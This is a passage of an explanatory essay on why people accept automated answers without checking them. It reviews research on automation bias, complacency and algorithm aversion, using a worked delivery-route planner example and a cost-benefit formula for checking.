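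Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were much more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. If people had wanted only to correct the algorithm's errors, they should have cared a lot about how large an adjustment they could make. A small one was enough, which suggests that they also wanted some say in the result. This fits the evidence that people value control. Letting the planner move two stops might make her more likely to press the button than a modest improvement in the software would.

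Experience can make people less willing to take an algorithm's advice. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, professional forecasters relied on it less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. In *Algorithm Augmented Work*, IT support workers solved problems both by hand and with an algorithmic tool, and only those with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. Beginners were less able to tell when its advice was wrong, and the most experienced workers were more inclined to reject correct advice. A planner with ten years' experience of planning routes is therefore well placed to catch the software's bad routes, provided she is willing to use it.

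## When accepting an automated answer without checking is a mistake

After pressing the button, the planner still has to decide whether to check the route before the van leaves. Skipping the check can be sensible, just as it is sensible that few people redo a pocket calculator's sums on paper. Whether it is a mistake depends on how often the software is wrong, how much harm a bad route would do and how much effort the check takes.

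### What a check is worth

Let $q$ be the chance that the automated answer is wrong, $d$ the share of errors that a check would catch and repair, and $L$ the loss from an error that gets through. Let $c$ be the checking cost, meaning the time and mental effort needed to find out whether the answer is right. Checking pays when

$$q \cdot d \cdot L > c.$$

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. In the invented example, the software produces a bad route 15% of the time, and a bad route loses all 100 units that a good one is worth. Suppose a check catches and repairs 80% of bad routes and takes the planner effort worth 4 units. The check prevents an average loss of 0.15 × 0.8 × 100 = 12 units, three times the value of the effort.

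| | Manual | Automatic, unchecked | Automatic, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good route | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Expected value of the route | 92 | 85 | 97 |
| Effort | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Expected value less effort | 82 | 85 | 93 |

The planner is right to use the software whether or not she checks its routes. Her mistake would be to send the van off without checking, which loses 8 units. She could also check the routes she draws by hand. If she caught her own errors as reliably as the software's, which is doubtful, the value of manual mode would rise to 84.4, still well below 93.

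The choice of mode and the decision to check affect each other when the modes are close in value. If the software takes 4 units of effort to set up, automatic mode is worth 81 without checking and 89 with it, while drawing the route by hand is worth 82. A planner should therefore use the software if she will check its route, but draw the route herself if she knows she won't.

With better software, checking is no longer worthwhile. If only 2% of routes are bad, a check prevents an average loss of 1.6 units but uses 4, so she is right to skip it. If the other figures stay the same, checking is worthwhile only when more than 5% of routes are bad. It is also less worthwhile when a bad route does less harm. If a driver can usually correct a bad route on the road, so that it loses only 30 units, checking the original software prevents an average loss of 3.6 units, slightly less than the 4 the check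 uses.

The relevant $q$ is the chance of an error in the route on her screen, which may differ a lot from the average. Suppose the software has old road data and fails on 54% of days with roadworks but only 2% of other days. If a quarter of days have roadworks, the average error rate is still 15%. Checking every route gives her a net gain of 8 units a day. Checking only on days with roadworks gives her a net gain of 9.8, because she skips many checks that would rarely find an error.

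All of this assumes she knows the error rate. If she believes it is 2% when it is 15%, she will skip checks she would have wanted to make, which is an appraisal error.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers call failures to check either complacency or automation bias. Complacency means monitoring automation less than its failure rate and the consequences of failure warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) similarly describes it as sub-optimal monitoring. Automation bias means using an automated answer instead of weighing the evidence, which Dzindolet and colleagues saw in the students who had to spot soldiers.

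Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

Complacency is easy to confuse with trust. Suppose the planner's software also tracks the vans during the day and sounds an alarm when one goes astray, but it occasionally misses one. Her trust is her opinion of the alarm, while complacency depends on how often she checks the map. She may trust the alarm and still check the map every half hour because a lost van is expensive, or distrust it and still spend the whole afternoon on the phone. Merritt and colleagues likewise treat a person's general tendency towards complacency as similar to trust but distinct from it. If a stray van delays the firm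 by only a few minutes, not checking the map is reasonable reliance, even on an afternoon when a van gets lost and she makes an omission error.

The crash near Cali is a case of automation bias, because the crew in effect treated the first beacon on the list as a recommendation. They reasonably relied on the computer to fly towards whatever beacon they selected, but accepting the entry without confirming it was a mistake. A wrong beacon could lead to a crash, so even a very small $q$ justified checking the chart.

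### Watching a machine that sometimes fails

People had blamed accidents on pilots' complacency for years before anyone measured its effects in an experiment. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed to provide the first empirical evidence of these effects in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Their 40 participants worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions.

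An early report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment in which 24 adults did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window, ran pumps to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges with help from automation. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position, and the automation was supposed to detect and correct the shift. When it didn't, the participant had 10 seconds to press a key before the gauge reset itself.

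Parasuraman and colleagues varied how reliable the automation was and whether its reliability changed.

| Group | Malfunctions the automation caught | Left for the participant in each block |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable | Alternately 14 and 9 of 16 | Alternately 2 and 7 |

The experimenters expected people to form a fixed opinion early about a machine that never changed, and to keep a more open mind about one that did. The results fitted this. The groups did about equally well in the first block, but the variable group soon did better, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation had missed. Detection in the constant groups stayed low. They improved when the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but never matched the variable group.

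The two constant groups did not differ significantly from each other, although one had to catch more than three times as many malfunctions. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain why the variable group did better.

In the 1993 paper, people missed failures when they also had to attend to the joystick and the pumps. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant.

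### Missing what the aid missed and following it when it was wrong

Parasuraman and colleagues compared people who all had automation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave an automated aid to only half of their participants, so they could see how people handled the same events without one. Skitka describes the experiment in her final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*

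In a simple flight simulator, 80 students kept a target centered with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right.

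Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the difference between the groups as a reason for alarm about cockpit design, but the students with the aid did better overall. The table breaks down both groups' scores. The last figure for students without the aid was calculated by subtraction.

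| Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(On the six silent events, any response counted as noticing, so those scores are a little generous.)

Students gained about 11 events by using the aid and lost about 6. If they had kept that gain and done as well as the other group on the remaining 12 events, they would have scored about 95. They were right to use the automation but lost points by not checking it against the gauges.

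The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still let it decide for them, which is a good reason to keep trust separate from automation bias. However, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions tended to make fewer omission errors (correlation of −0.35) and commission errors (−0.44). Commission errors rose most clearly with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task (0.66).

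In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether another person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. One member of each pair, the copilot, helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Having a copilot did not significantly affect omission or commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, or telling students that they must verify them, did not help either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

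In their review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true of Skitka's students if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a drop of about a third in commission errors would be worth having.

A person can make a commission error by never looking at the gauge, or by looking at it and believing the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these causes with imagined emergencies. In one, 70 students read that a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. They then decided 18 times which engine to shut down, each time with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

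A student scored +1 if she always followed the computer and −1 if she always followed the gauges. The average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. When 69 other students imagined a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about the oil pressure, the average was −0.01.

Skitka concluded that people in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the other instruments, rather than because they had looked and dismissed them. The evidence is indirect, since deciding on paper with the percentages spelled out is very different from steering with a joystick while messages appear. But the conclusion fits the results, and it means that a planner who sends out bad routes may be capable of recognizing one when she looks.

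### Whether missed failures prove complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from the number of failures a person missed. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention in the best possible way. To call her complacent, researchers have to show that she monitored less than the best strategy required.

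The objection is partly about fairness. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki as writing that calling behavior complacent "is to blame the operator", when poor system design may be at fault. It also describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a human factors specialist, to drop the word and ask whether the person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In the checking formula, someone who fails to perceive a risk has misjudged $q$ or $L$. Someone who accepts it may have judged both correctly and decided that the check isn't worth the effort.

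In the gauge experiment, malfunctions that the automation missed were visible for 10 seconds each, so a person could catch them all by looking at the gauges every 10 seconds, or 60 times per block. Suppose each look lowers performance on the other two tasks by 1 unit. With the less reliable automation, 60 looks catch 7 malfunctions, a loss of about 8.6 units for each one caught. With the more reliable automation, 60 looks catch only 2, a loss of 30 units each.

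If missing a malfunction loses her 20 units, she should watch the less reliable automation closely and never look at the more reliable one. She would then miss every failure of the more reliable automation without being complacent. Looking half as often would halve both what she gives up to look and the number of malfunctions she catches, so a compromise gains her nothing. If missing a malfunction loses her 50 units, she should look every 10 seconds in both cases.

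The experimenters didn't tell participants how serious a missed malfunction would be. They told them to focus on the joystick and the pumps, but also that they were required to supervise the automation. A participant who took the first instruction seriously could reasonably have let some malfunctions pass unnoticed. The 1992 report also has no fixed standard for adequate supervision. In another experiment in the same report, people noticed 50%, 40% and 25% of small irregularities in three automated tasks, and Parasuraman and colleagues described the first two figures as adequate supervision.

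The original data offer some evidence against the idea that participants were dividing their attention well. If the constant groups had been saving attention for the joystick and the pumps, they should have done better at those tasks than the variable group, but they did not do significantly better. The variable group caught far more malfunctions without doing measurably worse at its other tasks, so the constant groups could probably have done the same. With 24 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in performance, and it did not measure how tiring the extra watching was.

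Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) addressed the objection by calculating an optimal strategy for this kind of simulation. Their model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns a penalty to how people divide their attention between the tasks. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, as in the example where a missed malfunction carries a penalty of 50 units.

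When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others but had improved over time. They considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse as people grow used to a machine that nearly always works. The improvement weakens the complacency explanation more than the result itself, since the group still fell short of the best strategy, perhaps because its members were slow to learn where to look.

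Parasuraman and Manzey accept much of the objection in their review. They call a person complacent only if the person monitors less often than some standard or optimal value and the system performs worse as a result. They attribute complacency mainly to other tasks competing with the automated one for attention, and less to attitude. In their account, it affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it.

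Their account needs evidence of where people direct their attention, which several studies have measured. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded air traffic controllers' eye movements and found that those who missed a conflict that the automation had failed to flag had looked at the radar display less. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a simulated process plant in which an automated aid diagnosed faults, and compared the readings people looked up with those they needed to verify the diagnosis. This comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for because it sets a standard in advance. The standard is demanding, however, because under the checking formula, complete verification is the best choice only if every reading is worth the effort of looking it up.

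In *The effects of information and action automation on the complacency phenomenon*, Avril, Navarro and Cegarra (2019) also tracked the eye movements of 96 people doing three tasks like Parasuraman's. People watched the automated task less when its information was more reliable. Avril and colleagues take this as evidence that automating information can lead to complacency. But under the formula, people should check less when $q$ is lower, so the result alone doesn't show whether they were complacent or sensible. To tell, one would need to know whether they cut back by more than the improvement in reliability justified.

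Constant watching would be the wrong standard. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that people can't be perfectly vigilant, however important the task. Nobody can watch a map for eight hours without a break, so if a firm expects this of a planner, calling her complacent when she misses something won't help.

The objection has less force against commission errors. Someone waiting for a silent failure doesn't know when to look, so she has to keep looking. Skitka's students received an instruction from the aid about every 43 seconds on average, so they knew when to look and which gauge or part of the map to check, and the accurate instruments were on the same screen. Students without the aid had to watch the instruments the whole time, and their joystick performance was not significantly worse. A glance at the right gauge would probably have done the others less harm than following two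 thirds of the wrong instructions did.

The planner is in a similar position. Her software produces one finished route at a time, so she knows when there is something to check and doesn't have to stay alert for hours in case it fails. Checking takes less effort the more easily she can see from the screen that a route is bad.

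## Whether saving effort is what stops people checking

The fourth step in the argument about the planner is that people skip checking because it takes effort. Watching her send off a van without looking at the route doesn't show that this was the reason. She may have wanted to save herself 4 units of effort, but she may also have assumed that the software's route would be better than hers, felt that a bad route would be the software company's fault, or been on the phone.

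Her reason for not checking matters because it determines what would get her to check. A clearer map would help if she is saving effort, but not if she thinks there is no point in questioning the software.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka proposed three explanations in 1996 for why people rely on automation unchecked, and Dzindolet and colleagues later based their own framework on them. The first is that people save mental effort by using the machine's answer as a shortcut. Some adopt it immediately, while others consider further evidence but still give it too much weight. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

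The second explanation is that people treat the machine as an authority and defer to it because they believe it is more reliable than they are. The third is that people feel less responsible for a job they share, perhaps even when they share it with a machine.

The fourth explanation, from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is that other tasks compete for people's attention. A planner who is on the phone all afternoon may be working as hard as she can and still not check her routes.

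In their pure forms, the explanations make different predictions about what would change her behavior.

| Why she doesn't check | Checking becomes easier | A bad route costs her more | She has to answer for the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save effort | Checks more | Checks more | Checks more, if blame would cost her something |
| She defers to the software | Little change | Little change | Little change |
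| She feels less responsible | Little change | Checks more only if she sees the loss as her own doing | Checks more |
| Other tasks take her attention | Checks more, if a glance is enough | Checks more, but neglects other tasks | Checks more, but neglects other tasks |

The explanations make overlapping predictions, so one experiment is unlikely to show whether saving effort is what stops people checking. Effort and attention are especially hard to separate because, on the opportunity-cost account of effort, being busy is one reason checking feels effortful.

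### Making a wrong answer easier to spot

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the effort explanation with mazes. Participants had to say which of four possible exits the path from the start led to, and an "AI" suggested one. The suggestions came from a script that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. The results therefore don't depend on how good AI systems were in 2023, though people's expectations of such systems may have changed since.

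The researchers tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", reminded participants that they could reject them, and did not say how accurate the suggestions were. Participants learned whether their own answers were right during practice but not during the main part of the experiment.

The first experiment had 340 participants and used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Half the participants saw only the suggested exit. The other half also saw a highlighted line from the start to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line instead of solving the maze.

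Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The table includes results from two of their later experiments. The differences are in the units of a statistical model, not percentage points. A minus sign means people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Where the interval includes zero, the data don't establish a difference.

| Change | Mazes | Difference in acceptance | 95% interval |
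|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, with no line | Easy and medium | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Highlighted line instead of no line | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Highlighted line instead of no line | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Highlighted line instead of no line | Hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted line instead of written directions | Medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
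| Highlighted line instead of written directions | Hard | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted far more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. This fits the effort explanation, but in the checking formula a larger maze both raises the effort of checking and lowers the share of errors a check would catch. Some participants may have searched for the right exit, got lost and then accepted the suggestion.

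The highlighted line made a clear difference only on the hard mazes. On easy mazes, people could find the exit without it, so it saved them little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not help. In one, people estimated the calories in a photograph of food, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took them about as much work as making their own estimate.

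In an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who saw the line also chose the right exit more often overall on the hard mazes. This means the line helped people answer correctly and did not just make them more suspicious of the AI.

The second experiment comes closer to isolating effort. Another 170 people received the path as written directions beside the maze, a long list of words such as "left" and "up". The directions contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and in a further analysis they did no better than people who received no explanation. The comparison is weaker because the people who saw the line had taken part in the first experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign everyone at the same time. People can also lose their place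 more easily in a list of directions than on a highlighted line, so the directions may have made checking less accurate as well as more tiring.

If people skip checks because they dislike thinking, making a check easier should matter less to people who enjoy thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people enjoyed thinking with a short questionnaire. On hard mazes, the effect of the line did not reliably vary with their scores, perhaps because the mazes were so tiring that even people who enjoy thinking gave up. On medium mazes, the line did make less difference to people who enjoyed thinking, but this was another exploratory result.

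In the third experiment, the researchers tried to make the errors impossible to miss. Sixteen people saw a line that stopped when it reached a wall, and 15 saw a line that turned blue after crossing one. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion. That group was tiny, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to an AI whatever they see.

It is less useful as a guide to design. A program that can turn the line blue at a wall has already detected the mistake and could look for another path. Real software also makes mistakes that it cannot detect. The planner's software can't mark a low bridge that is missing from its data, but it could mark streets where the data is several years old so that she could check those first.

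Two earlier experiments by the same researchers showed no sign of a large effect, so the researchers stopped both early and did not publish the figures. Participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. In the harder condition without highlighting, at least 7 of 17 people in one experiment and 17 of 57 in the other said that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. Skimming may well be the reason, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. The maze experiments are good evidence that the effort of checking can matter, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

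### Paying people to be right

In the first three maze experiments, people received $4 for about 20 minutes' work, however many mazes they got right. Checking suggestions took time and earned them nothing, so accepting every suggestion made the most financial sense. Many people didn't do this, perhaps because they enjoyed the mazes, as a few said, or wanted to do the job properly.

The fourth experiment added a bonus. Each of 114 people worked on hard mazes and earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes, so someone who checked its answers perfectly would earn an average of 0.25 cents more per maze at the lower bonus, and 12.5 cents more at the higher one, than someone who always accepted them.

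People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. This is the clearest evidence that they were weighing the effort of checking against its value, because the bonus didn't make the mazes easier or the errors more visible. It also counts against simple deference, since someone who accepts the AI's answer because she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is has no reason to overrule it when more money is at stake. The responsibility explanation is still possible, because a loss of 50 cents may have made the answer feel more like the participant's own.

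In the same experiment, the highlighted line reduced acceptance by 2.47 units, while the larger bonus reduced it by 0.93. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate statistical models, but making the check easier seems to have reduced acceptance more than multiplying the reward by 50 did. This may be because people dislike an effortful task more when the reward is larger, as they did in the memory experiments by Westbrook and colleagues.

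The fifth maze experiment used a version of their pricing method. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 76 people choose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and with an explanation as well for fewer credits. People valued the highlighted line about 19 credits more than the written directions. They also valued it about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones. The amounts were tiny, since 100 credits on a medium maze were worth 10 cents. People earned bonuses for correct answers, so some of them may have been paying for a better chance of being right instead of for less work.

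In the more recent picture-classifying experiment by Holstein and colleagues, a bonus also led people to accept far fewer answers without checking them, but the extra effort did little to improve their accuracy.

### Making people answer for the result

If people fail to check because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable should help. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with pilots flying simulated flights in a glass cockpit, where computer screens replace most traditional dials. The flights included events that the automation missed or handled wrongly. The researchers made some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on performance.

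Pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance and for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. This may be weak evidence that accountability helps, because the researchers looked for the difference after the experiment. Careful pilots may also both feel accountable and check their instruments, without either causing the other. Accountability could still work despite the null result, since professional pilots already answer for their flying and an extra demand from an experimenter may have added little.

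In Skitka's simulator experiments, which she describes in *Automation*, students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility tended to follow wrong instructions more often (a correlation of 0.66). So did students who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate (0.59), which fits the authority explanation. How hard students said they had tried was almost unrelated to whether they followed wrong instructions (0.05).

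These figures seem to support responsibility and authority as explanations more than effort, but they come from only 39 students, who gave their ratings afterwards. Someone who has just spent an hour following a computer's instructions may conclude that it was in charge. The effort questions were about trying to respond faster and keep the target centered, not about trying to check the aid. A student could have skipped the checks because she was trying very hard to respond quickly.

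The experiment with copilots tested responsibility more directly. People often do less when they work in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 study that Skitka cites, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who worked alone. A copilot could therefore have made students less careful, but a second person watching should also have reduced errors. Skitka found no significant effect in either direction. Perhaps neither influence mattered, or they canceled each other out.

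If students had failed to check because they thought verification was the aid's job, ordering them to verify every instruction should also have helped, but it made no significant difference. The effort explanation fits this result better, because the order did not make verification easier and students lost nothing by ignoring it.

### Busy people and the urge to act

Competition for attention may well explain why people in the gauge experiments missed fewer failures when they had nothing else to do. It can't be the whole explanation, because people in the maze experiments had only one task and still accepted wrong answers. Skitka's students did have several tasks, but those with the aid found the work as difficult as those without it did, and said they had tried as hard. They were also no better at keeping the target centered with the joystick, so if they let the aid do some of the work to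 free their attention, they used that attention elsewhere, perhaps to respond to more events.

Attention is also a better explanation for silent failures than for wrong instructions. A busy person can easily miss a gauge that moves without warning. But when an instruction appears on the screen, she has already noticed that something needs doing and has to decide whether to look at one more thing before she does it.

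Skitka also considered whether people follow wrong instructions because they would rather do something than nothing. In her simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were to act, while the gauges often indicated that students should do nothing or something else. To test this explanation, she had 61 students imagine supervising a nuclear power plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. For half the students, only the computer indicated a problem, and for the other half, only the gauges did.

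On the scale from the engine scenario, where +1 meant always following the computer, students averaged 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. They favored whichever source indicated that they should act, rather than the computer in particular, and did so more strongly when failing to act could release radiation. Preferring a shutdown is reasonable when the alternative may be a radiation leak, but students in a similar study about a car also preferred to act when only the less reliable source indicated that they should, as long as stopping the car was safe.

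Some apparent unchecked obedience to machines may therefore be a preference for action that has little to do with machines or effort. This preference would affect a planner who gets an alert to reroute a van. It matters less for the morning's routes, because the van has to leave whether or not she accepts the software's plan.

### Making people think before they see the answer

If people accept a machine's answer to avoid thinking, a designer could make them think first. Researchers call a feature that does this a cognitive forcing function. For example, it might make people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tested such features in a 2021 experiment with AI advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, the features led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones. People performed best with the designs they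 liked and trusted least.

It can therefore be misleading to look only at whether people accept fewer wrong answers. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a person working alone would be right on 60% of any group of them. If she accepts every answer, she gets 80 right. Now suppose a forcing function leads her to reject 10 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 16 of the 80 right ones, and to answer those 26 questions herself.

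| | Questions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that she accepts | 64 | 64 |
| Right answers that she rejects | 16 | 9.6 |
| Wrong answers that she rejects | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong answers that she accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79.6 |

She accepts half as many wrong answers as before, but her score falls slightly, and she has worked out 26 questions that she could have left to the AI. Researchers would call this a success if they reported only how many wrong answers she accepted.

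The outcome depends on how accurate she is without the AI. If she would be right on 90% of the questions alone, the same pattern of rejections gives her 87.4 correct answers, an improvement over 80. But she would do better still by ignoring the AI, so this improvement is a weak argument for giving it to her.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making reliance on the AI take more effort. This fits the effort explanation, because people have less reason to accept an answer blindly when doing so saves them little work. The added effort also explains why people dislike these features. A planner who has to sketch a route before the software shows her one has already done much of the work that the automatic mode was supposed to save. If a full sketch takes her 10 units of effort, requiring it lowers the automatic mode's score from 85 to 75 unless it improves the final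 route. Asking her to name the two stops most likely to cause trouble would take much less effort and still give her something to look for.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

People may also skip a check because they have never seen it find anything. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a system that raised an alarm when something went wrong and then diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants saw the system miss faults, while the others only heard that failures might occur.

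Participants who had seen the alarm miss faults monitored the plant more carefully for faults that set off no alarm, and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors. They seem to have learned that the alarm could fail without concluding that the whole system was fallible. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on commission errors.

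Skitka found the opposite pattern when she explained the two kinds of error to students in words. They followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many silent failures. This may be because a student who has been told about wrong instructions can apply the lesson whenever one appears, while catching silent failures requires her to keep looking when nothing prompts her. Having seen a failure go unannounced may motivate her to keep looking more than a warning does.

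Neither type of training made checking easier or rewarded it. If effort is the only obstacle, the training must have worked by convincing people that the machine was wrong more often than they had thought, so checking seemed worth the effort. People would then have originally failed to check partly because they underestimated how often the machine was wrong. This would also explain why the lesson about alarms didn't extend to diagnoses, since a missed alarm is weak evidence that a diagnosis is wrong.

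How long the effect lasts may depend on what happens next. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. They report that the failures had stronger effects than the time spent with the aid. A planner who sees the software send a van under a low bridge in her first week may therefore still remember it after many good routes. She may also stop using the software, since seeing an algorithm make mistakes can put people off it even when it is the better choice. A firm that shows trainees failures should therefore also show them how often the software is right.

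### How much effort accounts for

The results from Skitka's simulator are hard to explain by saved effort. Students could usually check an instruction with a glance and believed about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. It seems odd to accept such a high risk of error just to save a glance.

But the students took part for course credit and lost nothing by responding wrongly. Under the checking formula, a high chance of error doesn't justify even a small effort if the loss is close to zero. Saving effort could therefore explain their behavior, but so could feeling less responsible, and the experiment doesn't show which does. An experimenter could test this by paying some students for each correct response and making others, with no money at stake, explain their errors to a supervisor. If effort is the main obstacle and embarrassment bothers the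 students little, payment should lead to more checking than having to explain errors.

The wish to save effort is clearly one reason people accept answers unchecked. In the maze experiments, where people had no other task to distract them, they accepted fewer wrong answers when checking took less work and when being right paid more. But these experiments can't show what share of unchecked acceptance comes from saving effort in ordinary work, where people are busier, have more at stake and often know the machine's record. They also give no reason to think effort is the only cause. Training changed people's behavior without changing how much work a check took, and some people follow instructions partly because they would rather act than wait.

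The evidence for fewer errors, and not just less trust in the machine, is strongest for the highlighted line on hard mazes, because people who saw it gave more correct answers overall. It helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones, whereas forcing people to think first made them reject both kinds more often. The bonus in the picture-classifying experiment led people to do a lot of extra work for a very small gain in accuracy. A planner who rejects more routes without getting better at recognizing the bad ones will mostly redraw routes that were fine.

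## Planning tools that produce a complete plan at one press

In the maze experiments, people could spot a wrong answer by seeing the highlighted line cross a wall. The planner has no such visible sign to look for, because her software shows a route that visits every stop, and a bad route can look much like a good one.

### Why a plan is hard to check

A van with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. A planner looking at one order per second would need 42 days to see them all. Many would be acceptable, and nobody in the office knows which is best, so she can only compare the software's route with another route, which somebody has to think of first.

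People also disagree about what makes a plan good. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that flight planners consider safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort, but that it is unclear how they trade these off. Some rules are also flexible. In the paper's example, 33,000 feet is reserved for eastbound flights over the continental United States, but controllers may let an aircraft fly west at that altitude if there is no eastbound traffic. So planners can't judge a plan only by whether it follows the rules.

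Planning software usually scores plans with a formula that its designers wrote in advance, and the formula doesn't cover whatever they left out. Engineers call such software brittle when it fails in situations its designers did not allow for. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) lists several causes, including designers who knowingly simplify the problem because of cost, time or technical limits. If the planner's software has no record of a Thursday street market, its Thursday route may be the best possible one by its formula and still leave the van stuck at the market. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, so she can catch the error only if she knows about the market and thinks of it.

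In the earlier example, a check took 4 units of effort and caught 80% of the software's bad routes. Suppose instead that only a third of the bad routes (5% of all routes) have a fault that shows on the map, such as a missed stop. To find the others, the planner has to draw her own route and compare the two, which takes 10 units.

| | Unchecked | Quick look | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad routes caught and repaired | None | 80% of those with a visible fault | 80% of all |
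| Chance of a good route | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Effort | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Expected value less effort | 85 | 85 | 87 |

A quick look now gains her nothing, and a full check gains her only 2 units, compared with the 8 she gained from checking before. She also does as much work as she would without the software, so pressing the button only gets her a second opinion. If a bad route lost her 80 units instead of 100, she would do best not to check at all.

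A planner may send out a bad route for several reasons. She may press the button because it is easier than drawing a route herself. The route on her screen may keep her from thinking of others. Or she may send it without checking it. One of these can happen without the others. For example, a planner who examines the route closely may still consider only small changes to it.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planning tool

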